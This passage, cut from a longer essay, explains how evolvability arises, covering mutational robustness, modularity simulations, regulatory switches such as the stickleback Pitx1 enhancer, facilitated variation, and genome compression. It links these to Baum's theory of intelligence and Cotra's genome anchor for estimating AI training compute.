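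Selection can still influence where on a network a population settles, and it can reshape the map itself when the map depends on how genes regulate one another. Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) demonstrated the first effect with P450 in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*. They evolved 22 lineages, each with a single sequence at a time, and one large population in which they tested 435 mutants per generation. The mutation rate and required enzyme activity were the same for both. At the end, 50% of new mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the single-sequence lineages.

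In a large, varied population, sequences with many harmless neighbours lose fewer offspring to mutation, so they become more common. In the hairpin example, this would raise the average number of harmless neighbours only slightly, from 17.3 to 17.7. Selection can't favour robust sequences in this way when a population has only one sequence at a time, because there are no others for them to compete with. The extra robustness spreads because it protects offspring now, although it may also make later adaptation easier.

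The effect occurs only when population size multiplied by the mutation rate per protein is much greater than one. Bloom and colleagues estimate that this product is about 10 to 100 for typical bacterial proteins and probably much higher for many viruses. It is probably too small in humans and other multicellular organisms, so most animals' proteins are unlikely to have become more robust this way.

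## Modularity: how separate parts can be improved separately

Most of the evidence on genotype-phenotype maps concerns single molecules. A body has many parts with different jobs, so its rate of adaptation also depends on whether a mutation that improves one part damages the others. A system is modular if it has many connections inside each part and few between parts. The economist Herbert Simon illustrated one benefit of modularity in 1962 with a parable, which Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) quote in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*.

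### Simon's two watchmakers

Tempus and Hora both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When Hora answers a call, only the assembly in progress falls apart.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either of them adds a part. Tempus needs 1,000 additions in a row without a call, and the chance of this on any attempt is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. On average, completing a run of *n* uninterrupted additions takes (1/0.99^*n* − 1)/0.01 additions in total, or about 2.3 million for Tempus. Hora needs 111 runs of ten, at about 10.6 additions each, or about 1,170 in total. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's answer was 4,000, but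 according to reading questions from MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch pointed out that his calculation was wrong.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often calls interrupt the work. If the chance of a call is one in 1,000, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora 1,116. With no calls, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora also has to join the subassemblies.

A half-built watch doesn't work, but every ancestor of a living animal worked well enough to reproduce. Offspring inherit earlier improvements whether or not their parts are modular, so evolution rarely has to start again from loose parts. The watch parable is therefore mostly about the benefit of cumulative selection. Modularity adds to this benefit by making later changes less likely to spoil earlier ones.

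Lorenz and colleagues go further and claim that modularity turns an exponentially large search into a manageable one. With ten modules and ten possible versions of each, there are 10 billion complete designs but only 100 module versions to test. This comparison exaggerates the benefit for evolution, since cumulative selection wouldn't test all 10 billion designs anyway. Lorenz and colleagues also note that the best design is often not modular, so a modular search may never find it.

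### Pleiotropy and the cost of complexity

Later changes can spoil earlier ones because one gene can affect several traits, which is called pleiotropy. A mutation that improves an animal's legs may also alter a jaw that already worked well.

Fisher's geometric model shows why this gets worse as traits multiply. The model represents an organism with *n* traits as a point in *n*-dimensional space, at a distance *z* from the best combination of traits. A mutation moves the point a distance *r* in a random direction, and it helps if the point ends up closer to the best combination. This happens only if the cosine of the angle between the mutation's direction and the direction of the best combination is greater than *r*/(2*z*). When *n* is large, most random directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, and the cosine is typically only about 1/√*n* in size. The chance that a mutation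 helps is therefore roughly the chance that a draw from a bell curve lies more than *r*√*n*/(2*z*) standard deviations above the average. If the mutation is a fifth as large as the distance to the best combination, the chance is 31% with 25 traits, 16% with 100 and 2.3% with 400.

Allen Orr used this model to calculate what he called the cost of complexity. With more traits, helpful mutations are rarer, bring smaller gains and are more likely to be lost by chance. Lorenz and colleagues reproduce a formula from Orr's paper in which the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/*n*. In the example above, going from 100 traits to 400 slows adaptation about 50-fold.

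John Welch and David Waxman found, surprisingly, that the disadvantage of having many traits remains even when each mutation affects only one group of traits. If the 400 traits are divided into four groups of 100, all equally far from their best values, each mutation affects a quarter as many traits, but the distance to the best combination within its group is half the total distance. These two changes cancel out, so 2.3% of mutations still help. In their model, modularity could even slow adaptation when every trait needed to change.

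The result is different if three of the groups are already at their best and only the fourth needs to change. A quarter of mutations affect that group and 16% of these help, so 4% of all mutations are helpful instead of 2.3%. The helpful mutations also bring larger gains, and by Orr's formula adaptation is about 13 times as fast. How much modularity helps therefore depends on how often the environment requires some parts to change while others stay the same.

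### A map that matches function

In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) approached the problem through computer science. In 1959, Richard Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by randomly altering their code. The changes scrambled what the programs did, so selection had no improvements to build on. John Koza succeeded in 1992 by representing programs as trees and swapping whole branches between them. He also used variation and selection, but his representation made some of the changes useful.

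Wagner and Altenberg concluded that mutation and selection can't improve every complex system. Improvements to one part must usually leave earlier improvements to other parts intact, and whether they do depends on the genotype-phenotype map. In the modular map they propose, each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function.

Such a map still has some pleiotropy. Upper and lower jaws have to fit together, so a gene that lengthens both is more useful than a gene that lengthens only one. The groups in the map have to match how the traits work together, and an arbitrary division could make adaptation harder. In animals, some of the independence between groups comes from separate regulatory switches for different parts of the body.

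Wagner and Altenberg thought that animals became modular mainly by losing links between parts that had once varied together. If one trait has to change while another has to stay the same, selection favours mutations that weaken the link between them. A simulation with 200 individuals and 100 genes showed that this kind of selection can change how strongly mutations affect a trait. But this took thousands of generations, and the trait itself evolved much faster.

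Another possibility is that genomes acquire new genes all the time and tend to keep the ones that disturb established traits least. Wagner and Altenberg said too little was known to judge how plausible these explanations were. Later researchers tested similar ideas by simulating networks and measuring how modular they became.

### How to score a network

The usual score, *Q*, compares the share of connections inside modules with the share expected by chance:

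*Q* = Σ [*l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)²]

The sum runs over the modules. *L* is the number of connections in the whole network, *l* is the number inside a given module, and *d* is the number of connection ends attached to that module's members. For example, two triangles joined by a single connection form a network with seven connections, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven of the 14 ends. The network's score is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Without the joining connection, the score would be 0.5, the maximum for a division into two modules. Ten equal modules with no connections between them would score 0.9.

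A program normally tries many divisions of a network and reports the highest *Q* it finds, so even a random network usually scores above zero. Some researchers therefore use a rescaled score, *Q*m, which is about 0 for a network no more modular than a random one and 1 for the most modular network possible. A *Q* of 0.4 in one experiment can't be compared directly with a *Q*m of 0.4 in another.

### Goals that vary in their parts

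Computer simulations of evolution usually produce tangled networks, because non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and often perform slightly better. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found a condition under which modular networks evolved. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises that experiment and a follow-up from 2007.

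The 2005 experiment evolved circuits made of simple logic gates. Each circuit had four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*. The first goal was to output "true" if exactly one of *x* and *y* was true and exactly one of *w* and *z* was true. The second goal replaced "and" with "or", so only one pair had to meet the condition. The experimenters switched between the two goals every 20 generations. Both goals required the same two sub-tasks, which were to check whether exactly one input in each pair was true.

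With a constant goal, evolution typically produced compact circuits with no clear modules, such as one with ten gates. With alternating goals, a typical circuit had 11 gates in three modules, two for the pairs and one to combine their answers. When the goal changed, a few mutations to the connections were enough to adapt the circuit. Circuits that started out modular soon lost their modularity under a constant goal. Switching between unrelated goals didn't produce modules, and usually kept the circuits from doing well at any of the goals.

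In the follow-up, *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon (2007) counted the generations that random starting genomes needed to reach a perfect solution. Goals that varied in a modular way greatly reduced the number, and the speed-up was larger for harder goals. The speed-up grew roughly as the time needed under a constant goal raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, depending on the system. With a power of 0.7, a goal that takes 100 times as long to reach when it is constant gets a speed-up 25 times as large, so it takes only four times as long when goals vary. Kashtan and colleagues suggested that each change of goal moves the population away from local peaks where it might otherwise stay.

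The speed-up is real, but it comes partly from the experimenters' choice of a series of goals with the same sub-tasks. Kashtan and colleagues describe the second goal as a source of extra information that guides evolution to a structure that can satisfy both goals.

Kashtan and colleagues explain the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has two inputs and two outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Fitness depends mostly on producing the right outputs, with a small penalty equal to ε times the sum of the squared weights. The first output has weights *a* and *b*. The first goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1), so *a* + *b* must equal 1. The solution with the smallest penalty is *a* = *b* = ½, which mixes the two inputs. The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires *a* − *b* = 1. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 satisfies both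 goals, and it makes the first output depend only on the first input. Alternating between the goals therefore leads to a modular solution, even though its penalty is twice that of the mixed one.

Under a constant goal, the weights quickly reach the line *a* + *b* = 1, then move slowly along it to the solution with the lowest penalty, in a time proportional to 1/ε. When the goals alternate, the weights move towards one line and then the other, so they soon reach the point where the lines cross.

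This explains the modularity better than it explains the speed-up. A system on the line already produces the right outputs, so the slow stage under a constant goal only reduces fitness penalties. In the circuit simulations, however, the speed-up was in finding a perfect solution at all. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no local peaks, and they expect that adding them would make the speed-up larger.

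### A cost on connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) showed that modularity can evolve under a constant goal if selection also favours shorter connections. It used a task from Kashtan and Alon's work, in which a small neural network must correctly classify all 256 possible patterns of eight pixels by whether there is an object on both the left and the right. One set of populations evolved for performance alone. In the other, selection also favoured networks with shorter connections, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time. Each set had 50 trials, each with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

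The median *Q* was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56% of the trials with a cost and in none of the trials without one. The cost didn't reduce performance. The median network with a cost got every pattern right, while the median network without one got 98% right.

Clune and colleagues then took perfect networks that had evolved with or without a penalty for connections, and changed the goal from detecting objects on both sides to detecting an object on either side. Networks that had evolved with the penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. When the two goals were swapped, the medians were 12 and about 220. The penalty therefore made adaptation about 20 times as fast. However, both goals used the same two sub-tasks, and modular networks should have the greatest advantage in this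 kind of change.

The controls rule out several other explanations. Replacing the connection cost with a random second objective didn't have the same effect, and neither did making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. Shuffling the positions of the inputs also gave similar results, so the modules didn't depend on the left and right pixels being on different sides. A connection cost even raised modularity on a task that couldn't be divided, though by less.

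In the two-output model, by contrast, the penalty on connections worked against modularity. Two weights of ½ have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1, so the penalty favoured many weak connections. Clune and colleagues penalised each connection equally, regardless of its strength, so a network could lower the penalty only by removing connections.

This explanation suits brains particularly well, because nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals. Several studies suggest that nervous systems keep their total wiring short. Clune and colleagues suspect that gene networks have similar connection costs, because there is limited room near a gene for the proteins that regulate it, but they say this needs more research. Connection costs and varying goals can work together, and the most modular networks in their experiments evolved with both.

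### Modularity and the exchange of genes

Michael Deem and colleagues proposed a third explanation, based on recombination. If a segment of DNA works largely independently of the rest, another organism that receives it is more likely to benefit. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (2007), Sun and Deem simulated 300 different structures, each with 1,000 sequences of 120 units. Each structure determined which pairs of units affected each other's contribution to fitness. Every structure had 346 of these connections, so it could become modular only by rearranging them.

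The sequences mutated and exchanged segments of ten units, and the environment changed 40% of the interactions every 20 rounds. At first, 22 connections linked units within the same segment, as expected by chance. This number rose steadily only when the environment changed and the sequences exchanged segments. Modularity fell if the environment changed more often than every five rounds, because the sequences couldn't adapt fast enough.

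Selection in this model probably favours modularity much more than selection in nature does. Sun and Deem ranked each structure by the average success of its sequences over 10,000 environmental changes and kept the top 5%. This is a very strong form of second-order selection, because it directly rewards structures that let whole populations adapt well over a long period. The results show that gene exchange can make modular structures more adaptable, but they are weaker evidence that such structures would evolve among individuals in a natural population.

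Lorenz and colleagues also cite experiments by Dusan Misevic and others on digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Organisms that reproduced sexually evolved more modular genomes and weaker epistasis than asexual ones, which fits the suggestion that sex favours alleles that work well in many combinations.

### Whether natural environments vary this way

The case for varying goals depends on whether some requirements change in nature while others stay the same. *Evolution of Modularity*, an online summary of a chapter in Alon's textbook, offers some plausible examples. An animal in a new habitat may find different food but still has to breathe much as before, so digestion and breathing can evolve separately. The ribosome, by contrast, has had almost the same job throughout its history, and most of its pieces have no obvious separate function. But the summary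 cites no quantitative evidence that natural environments vary in this way, and Clune and colleagues say it is unclear how many do, or whether they change often enough to produce modularity.

Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon provided some indirect evidence in 2007, when they reported that bacteria from more variable environments had more modular metabolic networks. A metabolic network is the set of chemical reactions a cell uses to process food and build its parts. Kazuhiro Takemoto tested for this correlation again in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013), using more complete data on these reactions, but did not find it. He concluded that gaps in the earlier data had probably produced it.

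The speed-up from varying goals also depends on how the goals change. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon found that evolved circuits adapted readily to new goals that resembled past ones. More recent simulations suggest that the benefit is less general. The University of Vermont's *One and done not enough* describes a study, published in December 2025, that compared populations across many kinds of changing environment. Change helped some populations reach higher fitness peaks and hindered others. Kashtan and Alon's circuits show that the right sequence of environments can help a great deal, but we can't apply their speed-ups to evolution in general.

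### How modular real organisms are

Networks of genes, proteins and metabolic reactions seem to contain modules. Lorenz and colleagues report that metabolic networks have many tightly connected clusters, and that these don't weaken in larger networks, whereas they would in comparable random ones. Measurements of protein networks are less reliable, because different laboratory methods sometimes identify largely different connections.

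A high modularity score (*Q*) isn't enough to show that selection favoured modularity. Roger Guimerà and colleagues showed in *Modularity from fluctuations in random graphs* (2004) that even random networks can have a high *Q*, because a program can usually find some division that looks modular. Gene duplication can also produce modules, since the copy starts with the same connections as the original. Lorenz and colleagues doubt that duplication explains much of the gene regulation in *E. coli*, which acquired most of its regulatory proteins from other bacteria. The geneticist Michael Lynch argues that mutation and chance can make gene regulation modular without selection for modularity.

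Even a modular network doesn't guarantee that mutations have separate effects on the body. Zhi Wang, Ben-Yang Liao and Jianzhi Zhang examined those effects more directly in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity* (2010), using data on large numbers of mutant yeast, nematodes and mice. Deleting a gene usually had a noticeable effect on only a small share of the measured traits, and the links between genes and traits were highly modular. Genes that affected more traits had larger effects on each one. When the researchers added this pattern to a model of adaptation, organisms of intermediate complexity adapted fastest, whereas in Orr's model the simplest do.

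William Hill and Xu-Sheng Zhang disputed this reading of the data in 2012. An experiment can miss small effects, so a gene with one large effect and many small ones can appear to influence only one trait. They showed that a model in which every gene affects every trait, by varying amounts, can produce data much like the real data, including the apparent modules. Small effects matter less than large ones, so parts could still evolve fairly independently even if every gene affected every trait. But we can't tell from the mutant data how much modularity reduces the cost of complexity in real animals.

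## Developmental toolkits: reusing old genes to build new bodies and brains

One well-understood way animals keep a mutation's effects within one part of the body is by controlling the same gene through several separate switches. Almost all of an animal's cells carry the same genes. A nerve cell differs from a muscle cell because different genes are active in it, and a body takes shape as its cells turn genes on and off at different times and places.

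### Genes and their switches

Proteins called transcription factors control genes by attaching to short DNA sequences. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA, often several hundred letters long, where several transcription factors can attach. If a cell contains the right combination, the enhancer raises the activity of its gene. A gene used in several organs often has a separate enhancer for each.

A mutation that alters the protein affects every organ that uses it, but a mutation in one of the gene's enhancers can change the gene's activity in only one organ. Enhancers are cis-regulatory, meaning that they control a gene on the same DNA molecule. According to the cis-regulatory hypothesis, mutations in cis-regulatory DNA account for most of the evolution of body form.

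New attachment sites also arise easily. *The Loci of Evolution* (Stern and Orgogozo, 2008) gives the example of SRY, a transcription factor involved in sex determination. It attaches to a six-letter sequence in which three letters are fixed and the others can each be A or T, so eight of the 4,096 possible six-letter sequences work. A random 1,000-letter strand of DNA would contain about two of these, and about 23 more sequences that a single mutation could turn into one. Enhancers also tolerate a good deal of rearrangement. One fly enhancer, which activates a gene in a stripe across the embryo, has gained and lost attachment sites during evolution but still produces the same stripe.

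### The stickleback's pelvic switch

The best-known example of a body part changing through one enhancer is the pelvis of the three-spined stickleback. Marine sticklebacks have a bony pelvis with a pair of sharp spines, equivalent to hind limbs. When glaciers melted about 10,000 years ago, sticklebacks colonised the new lakes and streams. *(Non)Parallel developmental mechanisms in vertebrate appendage reduction and loss* reports that more than 100 freshwater populations have since reduced or lost these structures. The loss is probably an advantage there, because predatory insects can grab young fish by the spines and fresh water may contain little calcium for bone.

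Growing a pelvis requires *Pitx1*, a gene for a transcription factor that also helps form the pituitary gland. *Changes in Cis-regulatory Elements during Morphological Evolution* describes how Frank Chan and colleagues found that fish without a pelvis had often lost an enhancer that activates *Pitx1* in the pelvic region. When they joined a DNA fragment containing this enhancer from normal fish to a working copy of the gene and put both into fish from a population without pelvic spines, the fish grew pelvic structures. Losing the enhancer affected mainly the pelvis, whereas losing the Pitx1 protein altogether would have affected other organs too.

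The deletions differ in size between populations, so the enhancer was lost many times independently. Kratochwil and Meyer (2019), in *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution*, explain how this could happen so quickly. The region contains many repeats of the letters TG, which can twist DNA into an unusual shape that breaks easily. In yeast, the version from sea-dwelling fish broke 25 to 50 times as often as the version from fish that had lost their pelvic fins. At typical mutation rates, repeated loss in so short a time would have been very unlikely. Because the enhancer is separate, losing it did fairly little harm to other organs, and the region's high mutation rate allowed the loss to happen quickly.

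*Whole-genome Comparisons Identify Repeated Regulatory Changes Underlying Convergent Appendage Evolution* reports that most of the other reduced-pelvis fish species it examined had their own deletions in the matching enhancer. Mammals lack a recognisable version of this enhancer, although they also use *Pitx1* in their hind limbs. Thompson, Capellini and colleagues (2018), in *A novel enhancer near the Pitx1 gene influences development and evolution*, found a second pelvic enhancer on the other side of the gene. A gene can evidently keep the same role for hundreds of millions of years while the enhancers that control it change.

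### Master genes and the shared toolkit

A transcription factor that controls many other genes can start the growth of a whole organ. The fly gene *eyeless*, called *Pax6* in mammals, does this for eyes. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring activated *eyeless* in the parts of fly larvae that normally become legs, wings and antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse gene also produced insect eyes in flies, because it activated the fly's own eye-building genes. *Eyeless* doesn't work in every tissue, and several of the genes it acts with can also trigger extra eyes, so it is one important switch in a network.

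Very different animals share a set of developmental genes that biologists call the toolkit. It includes the Hox genes, which mark positions along the body. *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (Gerhart and Kirschner, 2007) describes how such genes divide an insect embryo into about 100 compartments and a vertebrate embryo into perhaps 200, each with its own combination of active control genes. For example, bone-forming cells make ribs in the chest but not in the neck because different Hox genes are active in the two regions. A mutation can therefore change how one compartment uses a process such as bone growth without changing the process itself.

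### Facilitated variation

Gerhart and Kirschner argue that animals have mostly evolved by finding new uses for old components. About 79% of mouse genes belong to families that mice share with bacteria, other non-animal life or invertebrates. Sea anemones and humans both have roughly 20,000 to 25,000 genes. Most mutations that alter the working parts of these old proteins are harmful, but Gerhart and Kirschner argue that the processes the proteins carry out, which they call conserved core processes, are unusually easy to control and recombine. Small genetic changes can therefore produce large but functional changes in the body.

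One reason is what they call weak regulatory linkage, in which a simple signal releases a complicated response that the cell can already produce. In a vertebrate embryo, a small group of cells called the organizer causes its neighbours to form the nervous system. The neighbouring cells can form nerve tissue without instructions, but they normally block this by signalling to each other. The organizer secretes a few proteins that interfere with the block, rather than sending detailed instructions as biologists once assumed. Because the signal carries so little information, a mutation can move it, strengthen it or replace it without redesigning the response. For example, temperature or crowding determines an embryo's sex in some fish and reptiles, and a chromosome does in others, but the machinery that follows is similar.

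The theory also includes exploratory processes. Growing nerves send out more axons (the long fibres that carry their signals) than the body needs. An axon that happens to reach a muscle receives a protein that keeps it alive, and the others shrink back. Blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen. Neither process needs a map of the body, so both still work when the body changes.

Gerhart and Kirschner apply this to the evolution of wings from forelimbs. Muscle cells, nerves and blood vessels enter the limb from the trunk and arrange themselves around the bone and skin developing there. If a mutation lengthens the bones, the other tissues adjust without mutations of their own. If each change in bone would otherwise need one matching change each in the muscles, nerves and blood vessels, exploratory growth would reduce four genetic changes to one. The advantage could be much larger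 if a longer bone were useless until all the other tissues matched it, because selection would not favour the intermediate steps. Nobody has measured how often that would have been the case.

The beaks of Galápagos finches give the theory some experimental support. Arkhat Abzhanov and colleagues found that embryos of a species with a deep, heavy beak produce a signalling protein called BMP4 earlier and in larger amounts than embryos of a species with a small, pointed beak. When they added the protein to the developing beaks of chick embryos, the chicks grew deep, broad beaks whose parts fitted together and joined the skull properly. The experiment shows that one signal can coordinate a large change, but not which mutation caused the difference between the finches. As Stern and Orgogozo note, that mutation could be in the protein-coding part of another gene.

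### A simulated test

In *Facilitated Variation*, Merav Parter, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested part of the theory using logic circuits and folded RNA molecules. As in Kashtan and Alon's earlier work on modularity, some populations evolved under one constant goal and others under goals that kept changing but shared sub-tasks. For example, a circuit might first have to check whether exactly one of two inputs was true, and later whether the two inputs were equal.

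Populations that evolved under changing goals could switch between goals they had faced before, often in one generation and with only one or two mutations. Populations that evolved under a constant goal needed about 12 times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt to a new one. The genomes that evolved under changing goals had "genetic triggers", positions where one mutation switched a whole module between two useful forms. In RNA, a single change could open or close an entire hairpin. This resembles weak linkage, since a small change releases a response that had already evolved.

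The advantage was smaller for goals that neither population had encountered. Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers from both populations and let them compete. When the new goal combined familiar sub-tasks in a new way, descendants of the population with changing goals took over in about 75% of the runs with circuits and 68% of those with RNA. When one sub-task was completely new, they took over in about 70% of the circuit runs, but RNA molecules from the two populations adapted about equally fast. On randomly chosen goals, each population won about half the time.

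The populations with changing goals carried less genetic variation, because their genomes had to preserve the triggers. Gerhart and Kirschner expect populations with facilitated variation to carry more, because fewer mutations are lethal. The populations also lost their readiness to adapt within a few tens of generations once the goal stopped changing and there was even slight selection for smaller circuits. The simulation had no growing tissues, so it can't test whether exploratory processes speed up the evolution of bodies.

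### What gene duplication adds

Gene duplication, like enhancers, can let one function of a gene change without disrupting the others. Copying errors sometimes duplicate a gene, and one copy can then change while the other keeps its original function. For example, a duplication in an ancestor of Old World monkeys and apes produced two genes for light-sensitive proteins, and small differences between them now let most people distinguish red from green.

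Duplication can also split a gene's existing roles between two copies. If a gene has one enhancer for the eye and another for the limb, one copy may lose the eye enhancer and the other the limb enhancer. The animal then needs both copies, and each protein can become better suited to its own organ. Most duplicates break down through mutation, but those that survive can add new proteins to the toolkit without evolution having to build them from random DNA.

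### How much adaptation is regulatory

Hoekstra and Coyne (2007), in *The Locus of Evolution*, used gene duplication as one argument against the cis-regulatory hypothesis. If a duplicated gene can change its protein without harming other organs, then changes to enhancers are not the only ones that avoid side effects. They also saw no good reason for body form to evolve through different kinds of mutation than other traits do. Their strongest point concerned the evidence. Genome surveys had found plenty of adaptation in protein-coding DNA but had rarely looked at regulatory DNA. The most famous regulatory cases involved the loss of a trait, as in sticklebacks, and at the time nobody had identified the exact regulatory site that had changed.

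Stern and Orgogozo replied a year later with a survey of 331 known mutations behind evolutionary change in plants and animals. Only about 22% were cis-regulatory, which supports Hoekstra and Coyne on the overall count. But among differences in body form between species or larger groups, cis-regulatory mutations were more common than coding ones. Perhaps selection within a species often uses whatever mutations are available, and over longer periods favours those with fewer side effects.

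Stern and Orgogozo also rejected some of the usual arguments for the hypothesis. Differences in a gene's activity don't show where the responsible mutation is. Some Moroccan flies, for example, have extra bristles because a gene called *scute* is more active, but the mutation responsible is a coding change in a transcription factor that controls *scute*.

Later work answered part of the objection. Researchers identified the stickleback deletions in 2010. *Enhancer architecture and chromatin accessibility constrain phenotypic space during Drosophila development* cites a gained trait, the wing spots that some flies evolved when the enhancer of a pigment gene acquired new attachment sites. Headon (2015), in *Morphological Mutations*, reports that genome-wide searches for signs of selection suggest that noncoding DNA plays a larger role in adaptation to new environments.

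The disagreement continues. *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* argues that known regulatory cases are still far fewer than coding ones, and that regulatory mutations have side effects too. But coding mutations are easier to recognise, so a count of known cases is a poor guide to the true proportions. *Mutational scans reveal differential evolvability of Drosophila promoters and enhancers* accepts that regulatory changes are favoured in long-term evolution and in the evolution of body form, but describes their overall contribution as unsettled.

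Facilitated variation doesn't depend on the outcome, because Gerhart and Kirschner count changes to the regulatory parts of proteins as well as changes to enhancers. It matters more whether a few genes provide most of the useful changes. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* describes a catalogue of 1,008 cases in which researchers linked a gene to an evolved difference, and 111 genes accounted for 611 of them. This suggests that evolution repeatedly uses a small set of effective controls, but the figure is probably inflated because researchers often start with genes already well known from earlier studies.

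### A small genome and a large brain

The human genome has three billion letters, which can hold at most 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least 10^14 connections between them. Recording which neuron each connection leads to would take about 36 bits per connection, or 450 terabytes in all, 600,000 times the capacity of the genome.

The genome therefore has to specify proteins and rules of growth rather than a wiring diagram. These rules set, for example, when cells divide and which chemical signals axons follow. The brain's activity and experience determine many details of the wiring. If a brain region grows from a pool of dividing cells, one extra round of division doubles the number of neurons. A mutation that adds this round changes billions of connections at once. The changes are orderly because axons and blood vessels adjust to the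 larger region, as they do in a longer limb.

Evolution thus searched among compact genomes instead of among all possible brains. The kind of change a mutation makes matters more than the smaller number of possibilities. Randomly altering one connection in a large brain would have almost no effect for selection to act on, but altering a growth rule can produce a noticeably different brain that still works. The disadvantage is that evolution can't build in any network that has no short description, however useful. Compression also doesn't reduce the time and resources each trial takes, because a genome is tested only when an animal grows a brain and uses it.

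### Baum's claim about the genome

Eric Baum's 2004 book *What Is Thought?* makes the organisation of the genome central to a theory of intelligence. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the main passages. Baum argues that the genome is a valuable representation to search with because toolkit genes have something like meaning. The gene *eyeless*, for example, in effect codes for "build an eye here". On this view, once evolution had such units, it could search over combinations of them, for instance by adding long legs or enlarging the brain, instead of relying on single-letter changes that almost never do anything useful.

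Baum supports the claim with a rough calculation. He estimates that 10^35 creatures lived and died in the search that led to humans. With that many trials, testing every possible program could find the best one only up to a length of about 116 bits. Baum puts the useful content of the human genome at 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. If the number of trials needed rose only as the fourth power of the program's length, finding a program that long would take about 4 × 10^31 trials, fewer than the 10^35 available.

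The calculation rules out exhaustive search, but it doesn't rule out any form of cumulative selection. Baum assumed the fourth power without basing it on a biological measurement, so we can't use the result to determine how much the toolkit contributed. The figure of 10 megabytes is also uncertain, because the protein-coding 1.4% of the genome could hold that much by itself and, under the toolkit argument, regulatory DNA also plays a large role.

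The evidence for meaningful units is better. Experiments with *eyeless* and BMP4 show that changing one gene's activity can produce a complete organ in a new place or a well-formed beak of a different shape. But experimenters chose those genes because they already knew they had large effects. A random mutation is much less likely to affect such a gene, and when it does, the result may well be a misplaced organ, such as an eye on a leg. Baum also points out that evolution worked for billions of years before it had Hox genes, so the representation itself took a long search to find.

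### Cotra's genome anchor

Another of Cotra's six estimates, the genome anchor, uses the idea of a compressed search. Under this anchor, a transformative model would have about 750 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as many as the genome has bytes. The model would still perform 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for a human brain. Each trial would average about five years of simulated experience, because training would have to find abilities, such as learning quickly, that evolution selected over whole generations.

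One such trial takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median for the full training run is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which implies roughly two billion trials, or two to three per parameter. That total is about 30 million times smaller than the evolution anchor and about 30,000 times smaller than her estimate for an ordinary large neural network that learns from trials of about a year. The ordinary network's trials are shorter, but it would need far more trials because it would have about 400,000 times as many parameters.

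Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything like a genome. In the networks of 2020, each parameter took part in 1 to 100 operations per step, whereas a genome-like design would need millions. Researchers would have to understand how the genome builds a brain, or invent something equally good. She reasoned that if this were easy, they would already have done it to save money. The usual training methods might also work poorly on such a design, because they adjust parameters in small steps, and a small change to a growth rule can have large, irregular effects.

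She found another reading more plausible, in which engineers train an ordinary network and the size of the genome only indicates how many of the long trials it needs. But she thought that if this reading were right, there should already have been better results. Mice have about as much DNA as humans, so on this reading a model able to learn new video games quickly might have cost only $2.25 million to train, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network a tenth the size of a mouse brain. No such model existed in 2020. Her objection is weaker now because later models can learn many new tasks from a few examples. But their success doesn't confirm the genome anchor, because they have far more than 750 million parameters and learned mostly from text.

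If mice and humans have equally large genomes, we also can't infer much from genome size about how hard it was for evolution to find a particular brain. Genome size limits how much information evolution could have stored, but evolution could have gone through almost any number of failed genomes to arrive at that information.

### Evolving brains that learn quickly

Evolution may also have stored a readiness to learn. The 2026 *eLife* preprint *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* simulated this with small neural networks. Each network practised a task briefly, and the program selected those that performed best afterwards. Their offspring inherited the parents' connection strengths from before practice, with small random changes, so nothing a parent learned passed directly to the next generation.

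In one task, the networks had to link items such as a canary to attributes such as flying. Networks that had evolved for 4,000 generations still did poorly after the brief practice. With longer practice, they mastered the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks without this evolutionary history. Selection had made learning about ten times as fast without making the networks good at the task from the start.

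The reviewers had serious reservations. One considered the inheritance implausible because offspring received every connection strength, and a real genome is far too small to store them. The simulation therefore leaves out the compression that makes biological brains interesting here. The same reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that went through repeated short practice and random changes without selection, since it is unclear how much selection contributed. The networks were also tested on the same task they had evolved on, whereas real animals need to learn many different things. Another reviewer pointed out that researchers had already combined evolution and learning in much the same way.

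The tenfold gain also excludes the passes used during evolution. With 100 networks practising for 100 passes in each of 4,000 generations, the search used about 40 million passes to save each later learner about 1,450. About 28,000 learners would have to benefit before the total savings matched the passes used. Animal species easily reach that number because every member inherits the result, and engineers could reach it by copying a trained network.

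## Whether natural selection can favour future adaptability

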